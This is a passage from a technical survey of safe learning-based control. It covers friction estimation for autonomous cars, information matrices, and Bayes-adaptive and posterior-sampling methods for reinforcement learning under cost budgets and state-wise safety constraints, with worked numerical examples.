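$A$ stacks the regressors, $d$ picks out the unknown of interest, and $\lambda$ contains the weights that combine the readings to isolate it, with $\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$ the sum of their absolute values. The same weights apply to the errors in the readings. Regressors of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ isolate the first unknown with weights of ½ and ½, which gives a width of 0.4 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Regressors of $(1,1)$ and $(1,0.9)$ need weights of −9 and 10, which gives a width of 7.6. Both pairs satisfy finite excitation, but the second pair's width is too large to be of much use.

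Naveed and colleagues use this bound to score the drone's probes. The bound holds only if the drone flies exactly the planned path. Disturbances prevent this, so they treat the bound as an approximation.

### Beliefs and information matrices

A Bayesian estimator weighs contexts instead of ruling them out. If the errors are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and the belief is Gaussian with covariance $P$, the update is

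$$P_{\text{new}}^{-1}=P^{-1}+\Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Phi.$$

The added term is the Fisher information matrix of the reading. For one unknown it is $\varphi^2/\sigma^2$, where $\varphi$ is the regressor and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance. Information adds across readings, so 25 readings with a regressor of 0.2 give as much information as one reading with a regressor of 1. Set-membership identification does not guarantee that many readings with small regressors can replace one with a large regressor.

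The Bayesian estimator gets this advantage by assuming that errors are independent and average out. But a slight slope in the road or a misaligned sensor biases every reading in the same direction, so after a thousand readings the belief would be very narrow and centred on the wrong value. A context set with a large enough $\varepsilon$ would still contain the true value.

To compare probes, a planner has to reduce the information matrix to one number. Berrueta, Ranganathan and Chung use the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, in *Active Learning of Tire Parameters for High-Speed Autonomous Racing*. Naveed and colleagues use the logarithm of the determinant, after adding a small multiple of the identity matrix so that the logarithm always exists. If one probe yields information of 10 about one unknown and 0 about another, and a second probe yields 4 about each, the first has the higher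 trace (10 against 8), but the second has the higher log-determinant (3.2 against 2.4, with the identity matrix added). The determinant is related to the volume of the region of likely contexts, which stays large if any direction is poorly known. The trace is simpler to compute, but using it can lead a planner to keep measuring unknowns it has already estimated well.

Because tyre models are not linear in all of their parameters, Berrueta and colleagues replace the regressor with the slope of the predicted force with respect to each parameter, taken at the current estimate. The information matrix is then accurate only near that estimate, so a planner with a poor estimate may choose probes that are less informative on the actual road than it predicts.

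### Learned context encoders

Many reinforcement learning agents use a context encoder instead of an explicit equation for the dynamics. This neural network takes the last few dozen states and actions and outputs an estimate of the context, or a vector that plays the same role. The policy receives this output along with the current state. Engineers can train the encoder in simulation, where the true context is known, or train it to help predict the next state. The encoder needs no linear model and runs quickly once trained.

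An encoder is accurate on average for histories like those in its training data, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy on the particular road the car is on. It also cannot recover information that the actions did not produce. Suppose training used friction coefficients spread evenly from 0.45 to 1.05, and the car has been driving so gently that its recent history would be the same for all of them. An encoder trained to minimise squared error will then output the average, 0.75. For the 50-metre bend this puts the limit at 69 km/h, which is too fast in half of the possible contexts. The designer cannot tell from the output that the estimate is a guess, unless the network is also trained to report its uncertainty, and that uncertainty is reliable only for contexts that resemble the training set. A safe meta-learning algorithm that relies on an encoder therefore needs another source for its safety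 guarantee.

In *First, Learn What You Don't Know*, Davydov, Djeumou and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. They train a neural network on about 19 minutes of drifting data and use its outputs as regressors. On the road, they update only the last layer's weights, using the Gaussian formula. This keeps an explicit covariance, which a planner can use to choose probing actions. The covariance is still meaningful only if the learned regressors can represent the new dynamics.

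### Why informative actions are often close to the limit

Safety limits often restrict the same quantities that make a regressor large, such as force and speed. There are exceptions, such as a drone estimating the weight of its payload by hovering. Friction is one of the worst cases, as a standard tyre model shows.

Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, use the brush model, which treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles. For pure braking or acceleration, it simplifies to

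$$\frac{F}{F_z}=\mu\big[1-(1-s)^3\big],\qquad s=\frac{C\kappa}{3\mu F_z},$$

where $F$ is the tyre force, $F_z$ the load, $C$ the stiffness and $\kappa$ the slip. The variable $s$ runs from 0, for a freely rolling tyre, to 1, when the whole contact patch slides. At low slip the force is close to $C\kappa$, which does not contain $\mu$ at all. Differentiating with respect to $\mu$ at fixed slip gives $3s^2-2s^3$, which acts as the regressor for friction. The table applies the bound $4\varepsilon/\varphi$ with $\varepsilon=0.02$, equivalent to an error of about 0.2 m/s² in acceleration. The widths are approximate because they treat the force as linear in $\mu$.

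| Slip, as a share of full sliding | Share of grip in use | Regressor for μ | Bound on width of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 49% | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

In the running example, μ starts between 0.45 and 1.05, a width of 0.6, so a tyre at half its grip guarantees no narrowing. The pessimistic car takes the bend at 53 km/h, which uses 56 per cent of the available grip if the road is dry and μ is 0.8. Applying the same curve to cornering gives a regressor of about 0.15 and a bound of 0.55, barely below the initial width. If μ is 0.45, the same bend takes the tyres to their limit and the regressor is close to 1. Cautious driving therefore quickly reveals that a road is as slippery as feared, but is slow to reveal that it has more grip.

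Ojala measured how much low-slip data worsened friction estimates in a simulated drive over patches of different friction. The route included deliberately harsh braking, acceleration and steering. Four standard online estimators that used all the data had mean absolute errors of 0.26 to 0.29 in the friction coefficient μ. When they ignored readings in which slip was within three standard deviations of zero, the errors fell to between 0.10 and 0.14.

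The estimators' reported uncertainty was also poor. The true value should lie within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68 per cent of the time, but it did so only 8 to 38 per cent of the time with all the data, and 88 to 90 per cent of the time without the low-slip data. The low-slip readings probably made the estimates worse, although in theory an extra reading cannot hurt a Bayesian estimator on average, because the estimators used simplified tyre models and noisy slip measurements and their error model did not fully account for either.

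The amount of slip needed depends on what the controller has to learn. In *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data*, simulated data with up to 8 per cent slip gave an accurate fit up to the peak of the tyre curve, but not for a fully sliding tyre. Only data with up to 75 per cent slip captured the whole curve. A controller designed to avoid sliding doesn't need the last part of the curve. Road cars rarely reach even the peak. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* calculates that a driver would use the full friction of a dry road only at an acceleration of 10.8 m/s², which is greater than gravity.

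Experiments on a real car suggest that a controller can learn enough to perform a manoeuvre without doing it first. Davydov and colleagues tested a Toyota Supra on 4.5-second drives, which their planner chose to be informative while keeping the car within the track limits. The car steered both ways and used more engine torque than on a straight reference drive, but it did not quite drift. Their measure of uncertainty about rotation fell from 3.05 to 1.43 after the straight drive, to 0.81 after one informative drive and to 0.49 after two. With the model from two informative drives, the car then drifted through a figure of eight in all three attempts. It lost the drift after the first change of direction when it used the model from the straight drive. The informative drives still worked the tyres hard, and a closed track has more room for error than a public road.

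### When the error bound is too small

Set-membership identification is guaranteed to keep the true context only if no error exceeds $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. Suppose the true context is 0.50, the regressor is 1 and the designer sets $\varepsilon=0.1$, but a gust produces an error of 0.15. The reading is 0.65, so the method keeps only contexts from 0.55 to 0.75 and discards the true one. If the next error is −0.05, the reading is 0.45, which allows 0.35 to 0.55. The only value in both ranges is 0.55, so the agent wrongly concludes that the context is exactly 0.55. If the next error is −0.06 instead, the ranges don't overlap, so the set is empty.

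An empty set proves that some assumption is false, so the agent can return to its original set, raise $\varepsilon$ and reprocess the data. If the set is small but excludes the true parameter value, the agent has no such warning. A weak regressor makes the error worse, because the interval moves by the error divided by $\varphi$. At a regressor of 0.2, an error that exceeds the bound by 0.05 can put the edge of the set 0.25 beyond the true value. A large enough $\varepsilon$ avoids this, but the width of the set grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the agent learns more slowly.

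### When the model is wrong

If no value of $\theta$ reproduces the real dynamics, there is no true context to keep. Berrueta and colleagues fitted a simplified tyre model to 30 minutes of data from a race car that reached 115 mph. The fit improved the predicted accelerations, but mismatches remained, which they attribute to the model. For example, the model treated the force along the car as proportional to slip and tended to overpredict that force. More data of the same kind would not correct this. A designer can raise $\varepsilon$ to cover the mismatch or use a richer model, which has more unknowns to excite.

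Zhou and colleagues' controller detects the problem while driving. Its estimator uses the brush model only below full sliding, so data from saturated tyres do not fit it. A monitor uses recent data to estimate how steeply force rises with slip. If the slope falls below a threshold, the estimator stops learning, moves its grip estimate partway towards the lowest value considered possible and resets its learning rate to a high initial value. It resumes learning when the slope recovers. In simulations with μ from 0.2 to 1.05, the complete controller took 24.4 per cent less time than a conservative baseline.

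The monitor gives up some information for safety. In the brush model, the force on a fully sliding tyre is $\mu F_z$, so an estimator that also modelled sliding could infer μ directly from it. Oeltjen and colleagues estimate μ without a tyre model, as the highest acceleration, in units of gravity, that the car has reached without slipping. On their one-tenth-scale car, the estimates averaged 0.71 on tile, 1.04 on cardboard and 0.86 on acrylic, against measured values of 0.69, 1.02 and 0.84. Their detector found all 148 slips in the tests, but about half a second late on average, which is too late to enforce a state-wise limit on sliding.

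### When the context changes again

A set of possible contexts that can only shrink cannot track a context that changes. Suppose a car has narrowed μ to between 0.75 and 0.85 on a dry road, and rain lowers the true value to 0.5. The set no longer contains the true value and never will again. If the car drives hard, its readings soon become inconsistent with every value in the set. If it drives gently, the readings still fit the old set well enough, and the first clear contradiction may be a slide. The estimate of Oeltjen and colleagues has the same weakness because it is a running maximum, which cannot fall. A car that moves from cardboard to tile needs to restart it.

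The simplest remedy is to widen the set over time by the most the context could have changed. If μ can drift by at most 0.001 per second, the agent moves each end of the interval outward by that much each second. Without informative data, a set of width 0.1 then widens to 0.6 in about 250 seconds. A sudden change, such as a patch of ice, needs a much larger allowance, and under state-wise safety the agent may never be able to rely on a narrow set.

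A Bayesian estimator can add drift variance to its belief at every step, or discount old data by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ just below 1:

$$P_{\text{new}}^{-1}=\lambda P^{-1}+\Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Phi.$$

With $\lambda=0.99$, the estimator has an effective memory of about 100 readings. A smaller $\lambda$ follows changes faster but makes the estimate noisier. Forgetting also makes persistent excitation necessary. An agent can learn a constant context once and then drive gently, but if it discounts old data, it must keep exciting the system to maintain its estimate. After 500 uninformative steps at $\lambda=0.99$, less than 1 per cent of the original information remains, so the estimator reacts strongly to new noise. Zhou and colleagues include a term that keeps raising the learning rate, which has a similar effect to forgetting, and they freeze the rate once it reaches a cap.

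Friction often depends more on place than on time, so an agent can also index old data by location instead of discarding it by age. After a drive, Ojala's method keeps only the high-slip readings, takes the highest friction values in each 20-metre stretch and fits a smooth curve along the route. The mean error was 0.05, half that of the best online estimator, although the curve was less accurate where friction changed abruptly. Other cars could use such a map to slow down before a slippery stretch, provided that the surface has not changed and that an earlier car came close enough to its limit there to measure the friction.

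## Bayes-adaptive problems with a cost budget

An agent that learns while it acts has to decide how much of its safety budget to use for learning. Researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning treat this as planning over the information state, as in dual control, and add the safety limit as a constraint on the plan.

### The belief as part of the state

Suppose the transition rule $P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$ depends on an unknown context $\theta$, over which the agent has a belief $b$. The agent predicts the next state by averaging over the belief:

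$$\bar P(s'\mid s,b,a)=\int P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,b(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Once the agent sees $s'$, Bayes' rule determines the new belief $b'$, so the current pair $(s,b)$ and the action fix the probability of every next pair $(s',b')$. This turns an unknown problem into a known one with many more states, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Its Bellman equation is the one from dual control, except that the agent maximises discounted reward instead of minimising cost. A policy that solves it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy starting with the same belief has a higher expected reward, averaged over that belief. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose belief about how slippery a track is becomes more precise as it drives.

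If the only unknown is the probability of slipping and the prior is uniform, the belief needs only two counts, one for slips and one for successes, each starting at 1. The agent first predicts a slip with probability 1/2, and raises this to 2/3 after seeing one slip. If every transition probability is unknown, the belief needs a count for each combination of state, action and next state. That makes 50 counts for five states and two actions, and 348,480 for a maze with 264 states and five actions. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of pairs of state and belief that a planner has to consider is multiplied by the number of states with each step it looks ahead. With five states, that is nearly 10 million pairs after ten steps.

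One shortcut, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as simple but effective, is to freeze the belief while planning and update it only between plans. This keeps the planning problem at its original size, but the planner then assigns no value to gaining information, so the agent learns only passively.

### Paying for exploration

The Bayes-adaptive constrained Markov decision process adds a cost budget $d$. Write $R_\theta(\pi)$ and $C_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward and cost of policy $\pi$ in context $\theta$, and $b_0$ for the prior. The agent solves

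$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b_0}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b_0}\big[C_\theta(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

The policy may depend on the belief, so it can act differently after different observations.

For example, a car faces ten identical bends on a road that is equally likely to be grippy or slippery. Taking a bend fast earns a reward of 1, but on a slippery road the car also slides, at a cost of 1. Taking it slowly has no reward or cost. The budget is 0.5 expected slides, without discounting. Each fast bend has an expected cost of 0.5, so a driver who ignores what happens can take only one bend fast, for a reward of 1. A driver who learns also takes the first bend fast, at the same expected cost. If the car doesn't slide, the road is grippy, and the driver can take the other nine bends fast at no cost. If it slides, the driver goes slowly from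 then on. The expected reward is 5.5.

It matters when the agent uses its budget. A planner with a frozen belief has no reason to prefer any of the ten bends, so it might choose the last one, where the information is useless. If the budget were only 0.25, the best plan would be to toss a coin and test the first bend only if it lands heads, for an expected reward of 2.75. Optimal policies under a cost budget often need to randomise like this.

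To plan step by step, the agent has to keep track of what is left. After paying $c(s_t,a_t)$, its remaining budget is

$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The remaining budget is divided by $\gamma$ because later costs are discounted, so the same budget covers more of them. The planner's state now consists of the physical state, the belief and the remaining budget.

### The first workable algorithms

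Kim, Kim and Poupart (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, extended the Bayesian planner BEETLE to handle cost budgets, calling the result CBEETLE. It stores plans as pairs of functions of the unknown transition probabilities, one for expected reward and one for expected cost. These functions are polynomials whose number of terms grows exponentially during planning, so CBEETLE approximates them with a fixed set of simpler functions. It also improves its plans only at a sample of beliefs, 500 in the smaller test problem.

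At each of these sampled points, a small linear programme finds the mixture of stored plans that has the highest expected reward while keeping expected cost within the remaining budget. This divides the budget among the possible next states, and one state can get a much larger share than another.

Kim and colleagues' first test was a chain of five states. One action earns 10 at the end of the chain and costs 1 wherever the agent uses it, while the other earns 2 and costs nothing. Each action has the opposite effect with probability 0.2, and the agent has to learn this probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible cost is 100. Budgets of 75, 50 and 25 gave average costs of 75.05, 49.96 and 25.12. The rewards were 88 to 89 per cent of what they list as the "utopic" value, presumably that of an agent that knows the slip probability. Planning took 2.4 minutes with a budget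 of 75 and 81 minutes with a budget of 25.

The second test was the 264-state maze, where a robot collects flags and every step costs 1 unless it rests at its charging station. With a discount factor of 0.95, constant movement would use up a budget of 18 in about 45 steps. The algorithm found a policy in which the robot rested at the station between flags, at a cost of 17.96, just within the budget. Planning took about twelve hours.

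Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, wrote the whole problem as a single linear programme. The variable $y(s,b,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with belief $b$. Reward and cost are both linear in $y$:

$$\max_{y\ge0}\sum_{s,b,a}r(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,b,a}c(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)\le d,$$

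together with one balance equation for each pair $(s',b')$:

$$\sum_a y(s',b',a)=\mathbf 1\big[(s',b')=(s_0,b_0)\big]+\gamma\sum_{s,b,a}\bar P(s',b'\mid s,b,a)\,y(s,b,a).$$

The balance equations set the visits to each pair equal to the discounted arrivals there, plus the initial visit if the agent starts there. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to its $y$.

This programme has infinitely many variables because there are infinitely many beliefs. Lee and colleagues kept only the beliefs that arose while a random policy ran for 50 steps. When the true next belief was not in this sample, their model moved to a similar one that was. The table gives their results for both methods on the chain and on a cliff problem, where states near the edge carry a cost. CBRL-ALP is the single linear programme.

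| Problem | Budget | CBEETLE: reward, cost, minutes | CBRL-ALP: reward, cost, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 356, 99.6, 1.2 | 340, 91.3, 0.1 |
| Chain | 25 | 219, 25.0, 34.8 | 235, 23.7, 0.1 |
| Cliff | 100 | 121, 91.9, 174 | 166, 64.8, 1.5 |
| Cliff | 30 | −105, 54.6, 207 | 150, 26.0, 1.5 |

The cliff results are more informative than the chain results. In the chain, the cost depends only on the agent's action, so an agent can meet its budget without learning anything about the dynamics. At the cliff, slips push the agent into costly states, and CBEETLE exceeded a budget of 30 by more than 80 per cent.

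Lee and colleagues also proved a bound on the error in the optimal reward:

$$\frac{\gamma\,\big(\xi(1-\gamma)+C_{\max}\big)R_{\max}}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)^3}\;\nu.$$

Here $\nu$ measures how far a belief can be from the nearest sampled one, $\xi$ is the safety margin that some policy can achieve, and $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest reward and cost per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\xi=10$ and both maxima equal to 1, the bound is about 109,000 times $\nu$, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the sampled beliefs are extremely dense. It also applies only to the reward, not to the cost the agent incurs. In a cart-pole balancing test with a budget of 30, the programme's predicted cost was 30.00 and the actual cost was 7.03. This error was on the safe side but reduced the reward, and the theorem does not guarantee that errors will be in that direction.

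### What an averaged budget allows

Suppose the road is dry with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1, and a policy costs 5 on the dry road and 55 on the icy one. Its expected cost is $0.9\times5+0.1\times55=10$, which exactly meets a budget of 10, even though its cost on ice is 5.5 times the budget. In general, under a budget $d$, a policy's cost in a context with prior probability $p$ can be as high as $d/p$, which is 100 for the icy road.

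This is the averaging problem of domain randomisation again, but a Bayes-optimal planner makes it worse, because it looks for the contexts where overspending earns the most. In the example of the ten bends, the driver who learns slides once on every slippery road, which is twice the budget, and offsets this with the grippy roads. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives a medical parallel: an aggressive treatment may be best for most patients and still harm a minority. (Risk measures over contexts, which put more weight on such minorities, are a compromise between the average and the worst case.)

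The planner may knowingly exceed its budget in some cases. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover with an expected-cost budget of 5 that chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A gives a higher reward but has an even chance of being rocky, which costs 10. The rover first takes a look, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If it sees rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8, but the optimal plan still sends it in, because the expected cost is 2 in the other half of cases, which brings the average to 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A rover that made a new plan after seeing rocks would choose tunnel B, contradicting the original plan.

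Their remedy is to apply the budget at every belief the agent can reach, so that the cost so far plus the expected future cost never exceeds the original budget. On the icy road, an agent that recognises the ice after using 3 of its 10 units may then choose only plans with an expected cost of 7 or less. The remedy helps little if most of the cost arrives before the agent recognises the ice, because until then the expected cost still averages in the chance that there is no ice.

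A stricter alternative is a budget for each context separately:

$$C_\theta(\pi)\le d\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ in the context set}.$$

This rules out the policy that costs 55 on ice, however unlikely ice may be. The prior's probabilities also no longer need to be right, as long as the true context is in the set. But with ten bends and a budget of 0.5 in each context, the driver may slide on a slippery road only half the time. The two roads look the same before the first fast bend, so the driver can test the grippy road only half the time as well, and the expected reward falls from 5.5 to 2.75. Under a limit that must hold at every state, the driver could never test.

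### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one context at random from its belief and plans as if that context were true. It follows the plan until the episode ends, then updates the belief. The agent explores because an uncertain belief produces varied draws. Researchers judge such methods by regret, the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy that knows the dynamics. Regret is sublinear if the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, without constraints, the method achieves the best possible regret rate for any prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, though, that such guarantees hold on average over the prior, so the method can still learn badly on individual problems.

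Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, added a cost budget. Their agent doesn't need a safe policy to start from. It needs only a number $c_0$ below the budget $d$, such that in every possible context some policy costs at most $c_0$. In episode $k$ the agent samples a context and subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward. It then solves an ordinary problem without constraints. The multiple is proportional to a price $\lambda_k$, which the agent adjusts after each plan:

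$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\hat C_k+\xi_k-d\big).$$

$\hat C_k$ is the cost of the plan in the sampled context, and $\xi_k$ is a safety margin that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. If the plan's cost comes too close to the budget, the penalty on cost increases in the next episode.

Over $K$ episodes, the reward regret grows as $\sqrt K$, so four times as many episodes only double the regret. The total constraint violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on $K$. Sampling errors alone would add violations that grow as $\sqrt K$, but the safety margins add up at the same rate and cancel them.

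The constant in the bound can be very large. Kalagarla and colleagues tested their method on a video stream with 11 buffer levels, two speeds and ten steps per episode. For this problem, the proof's starting phase lasts 1.2 million episodes, but they ran only 400,000. The leading term of the bound is about 6 million units of violation, while even an agent that always used the faster, restricted speed could have accumulated at most 2 million. They also cut the safety margin to a twentieth of its theoretical value to avoid excessive caution.

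In practice the agent did much better than the bound. Its running total of violation was negative for almost the whole run, although a few early policies exceeded the budget because the penalty on cost starts at zero. This total is a signed sum, so 99 episodes that each stay 1 unit under the budget cancel one that exceeds it by 99. The guarantee also averages over the prior. Both properties make it weaker than a budget that holds in every episode. Another algorithm, which starts from a known safe policy, is guaranteed with high probability to have no violations, but it relied on that policy for so long that its reward regret grew almost linearly.

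Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, count only overshoots, so periods under budget cannot offset periods over it. Their bound on violations grows with the square root of time instead of staying constant. They define overshoots step by step, but if costs were 0 or 1, even an optimal policy would accumulate these steadily, so the bound makes most sense for each policy's average cost. Constraints also create the problem that a sampled context may have no policy that meets the budget. In that case, their agent goes to the state it has visited least and gathers data until the samples become feasible.

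### Work since 2025

Recent methods have moved away from the single average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible dynamics models from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened budget in every one. After each episode, the algorithm corrects the samples wherever they contradict the data. A second constraint makes the policy explore by requiring it to encounter a set amount of model uncertainty. This constraint has no effect if the best policy for the task already does so.

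Under the assumptions of Vignola and colleagues, every policy the agent tries keeps its expected cost within the budget in the true dynamics, with high probability. Learning also ends after finitely many episodes with a policy that is near-optimal among those the agent can reach by safe steps. They assume, among other things, that the agent starts with a policy that is safe, with some margin, in all the dynamics it considers possible, and that it draws enough samples of the dynamics for one to lie close to the truth. With 95 per cent confidence and plausible constants, their theorem requires about 66,000 samples for a system with two state variables and 1.5 billion for one with four. They report that far fewer are enough in practice.

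In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method stayed within the budget throughout training, while a version that enforced the budget only in the average model did not. In a test on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle, starting from recorded data, the method improved on the initial policy without exceeding the cost limit. The average-model version again incurred a higher cost. The car used an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the test had only three repetitions. The method also doesn't plan over future beliefs as a Bayes-adaptive agent would, so it uses a threshold, rather than the value of the information, to decide how much to explore.

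Other researchers keep the adaptive planning but approximate it with a neural network. In in-context reinforcement learning, a network with fixed weights receives the whole history of states, actions, rewards and costs in place of a belief, and it adapts as the history grows. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) trained such a network with a separate cost budget for each episode, so that low costs in later episodes cannot offset high costs in early ones. The network also receives the remaining budget as an input, and a user can change the budget without retraining.

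Their hardest tests changed the layout of the task. In one, the agent moved through a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles it couldn't see, incurring a cost of 1 each time it stepped on one. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in the test. The agent's costs fell and its rewards rose from episode to episode, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. Two competing methods that updated their weights during the test did not learn to stay safe. Moeini and colleagues prove that their training objective has the right solutions, but this doesn't guarantee that a trained network will stay within the budget on a new task. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the same kind of per-task budget.

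### The prior and the single run

The newer methods handle large belief spaces better, mostly by giving up exact planning. The dependence on the prior is harder to remove. If ice is three times as common as the agent believes, the policy that costs 5 on dry roads and 55 on ice has an average cost of 20, twice its budget. If the agent thinks ice has a probability of 0.01, a budget of 10 allows a cost of 505 on ice. More data cannot undo the damage if the agent incurs that cost the first time it meets ice. In the method of Vignola and colleagues, the prior instead determines which dynamics the samples can cover.

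Even with the right prior and a budget in every context, a limit on expected cost allows severe single violations. Kim and colleagues suggest that, when costs are not discounted, a designer can rule out an action by setting the budget below its cost. But this rules out only plans that are certain to take the action. A plan that randomises can take an action that costs 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and still meet a budget of 1. Kim and colleagues leave two stricter limits for later work, one on the total cost of every run and one on the share of runs that exceed the budget. Vignola and colleagues likewise leave state-wise limits to future research.

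## Safety as a property of state and belief together

To plan under a state-wise constraint, an agent needs to know how likely it is to satisfy the constraint from now on, which depends on both its physical state and its belief about the dynamics. Suppose a car is already rounding the 50-metre bend at 67 km/h, which takes a friction coefficient of about 0.7. The road is either dry, with μ at 0.8, or wet, with μ at 0.45. If hard braking a minute ago left the controller 99 per cent sure that the road is dry, the car will almost certainly hold the bend. If the controller instead considers dry and wet equally likely, there is an even chance that the car slides, even though its position, speed and heading are the same.

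*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) treats safety as a property of the information state, so the same physical state can be safe under one belief and unsafe under another. Although a car's tyre grip does not depend on the controller's belief, the belief determines what the controller can guarantee and which action it takes next, and that action affects whether the car slides.

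### The probability of never violating

The safety value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with belief $b$, and then following policy $\pi$, is the probability that the agent never breaks the constraint:

$$Q^\pi(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}g_t\Big].$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 if the constraint holds at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The expectation is over the noise and the hidden context, which is drawn once from $b$ and then stays fixed. Because the terms multiply, a single violation makes the product zero, whatever happens at later steps. Under a cost budget, the terms add and can offset each other.

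The best achievable safety value satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,b,a)=g(s,b)\sum_{o}\bar P(o\mid s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b'),\qquad V^*(s,b)=\max_a Q^*(s,b,a).$$

The observation $o$ contains the next state, the reward and a reading of the constraint. The agent predicts $o$ by averaging over its belief, and Bayes' rule then gives the new belief $b'$. If the constraint is already broken, $g(s,b)$ is 0 and so is the value. Otherwise the value is the expected value after the next observation. As in Feldbaum's problem, information is useful only because $V^*$ depends on $b'$.

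Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, had already computed safety over an information state, writing the probability of staying safe as a dynamic programme with a multiplicative cost. Their controller has only noisy measurements, which may not reveal whether the system has already left the safe region, so its belief must also track the probability that the system has stayed inside so far. Li and colleagues avoid this extra variable because their agent observes the constraint exactly at every step. A related paper, *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014), warns that in such problems it is not necessarily optimal to estimate the state first and then control as if only the estimate mattered.

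The Bellman equation above is hard to learn from data because it can have many solutions. Consider a parked car that is safe and stays where it is. Its equation reads $Q=Q$, which any number satisfies, so a learning algorithm that starts with an estimate of 0.3 would keep it. Li and colleagues fix this with a safety discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1:

$$Q(s,b,a)=(1-\gamma_h)\,g(s,b)+\gamma_h\,g(s,b)\sum_{o}\bar P(o\mid s,b,a)\,V(s',b').$$

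For the parked car this becomes $Q=(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h Q$, whose only solution is $Q=1$. In general, each update multiplies the largest error in the estimate by at most $\gamma_h$, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

If the episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$, the discounted value is the probability that it ends before any violation. As $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, the discounted value of any fixed policy approaches the probability of never violating, but at ordinary discount factors the two can differ greatly. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the episode lasts about 100 steps on average, and a policy that is certain to crash at step 300 still has a value of 0.95. A finite horizon is still often more useful, because with unbounded noise every policy may fail eventually, and the undiscounted value would be 0 everywhere.

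### When probing is the safe choice

Suppose a vehicle on a tidal flat must leave before the water rises. It can take a northern or a southern route. One is firm and the other is too soft to cross, but it is unknown which. The vehicle can also drive onto a test patch, which shows which route is firm but carries a 2 per cent risk of getting stuck. The table gives the probability of survival for each choice.

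| Belief that the northern route is firm | Go north | Go south | Probe, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

When the two contexts are equally likely, the vehicle survives half the time if it commits without probing and 98 per cent of the time if it probes. Probing is the safest action at any belief between 0.02 and 0.98. Outside that range, one context is already so likely that probing would add more risk than it removes.

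A safety test might approve an action only if it is safe in every context still possible, with no allowance for later learning. Such a test rejects each route because the other may be the firm one, and it rejects the probe because of the 2 per cent hazard. Even without that hazard, the test would approve neither route after the probe, because it assumes the vehicle learns nothing from the probe and neither route is safe in both contexts. The vehicle therefore stays where it is until the water rises.

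The mistake is to ignore learning, not to demand safety in every context. The plan "probe, then take the firm route" survives with probability 0.98 in each of the two contexts. Computer scientists model such problems as multiple-environment Markov decision processes, in which a single strategy must succeed in every listed environment but may use what it observes along the way. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) includes a small example, much like the tidal flat, in which an agent must first work out which environment it is in because a wrong guess fails.

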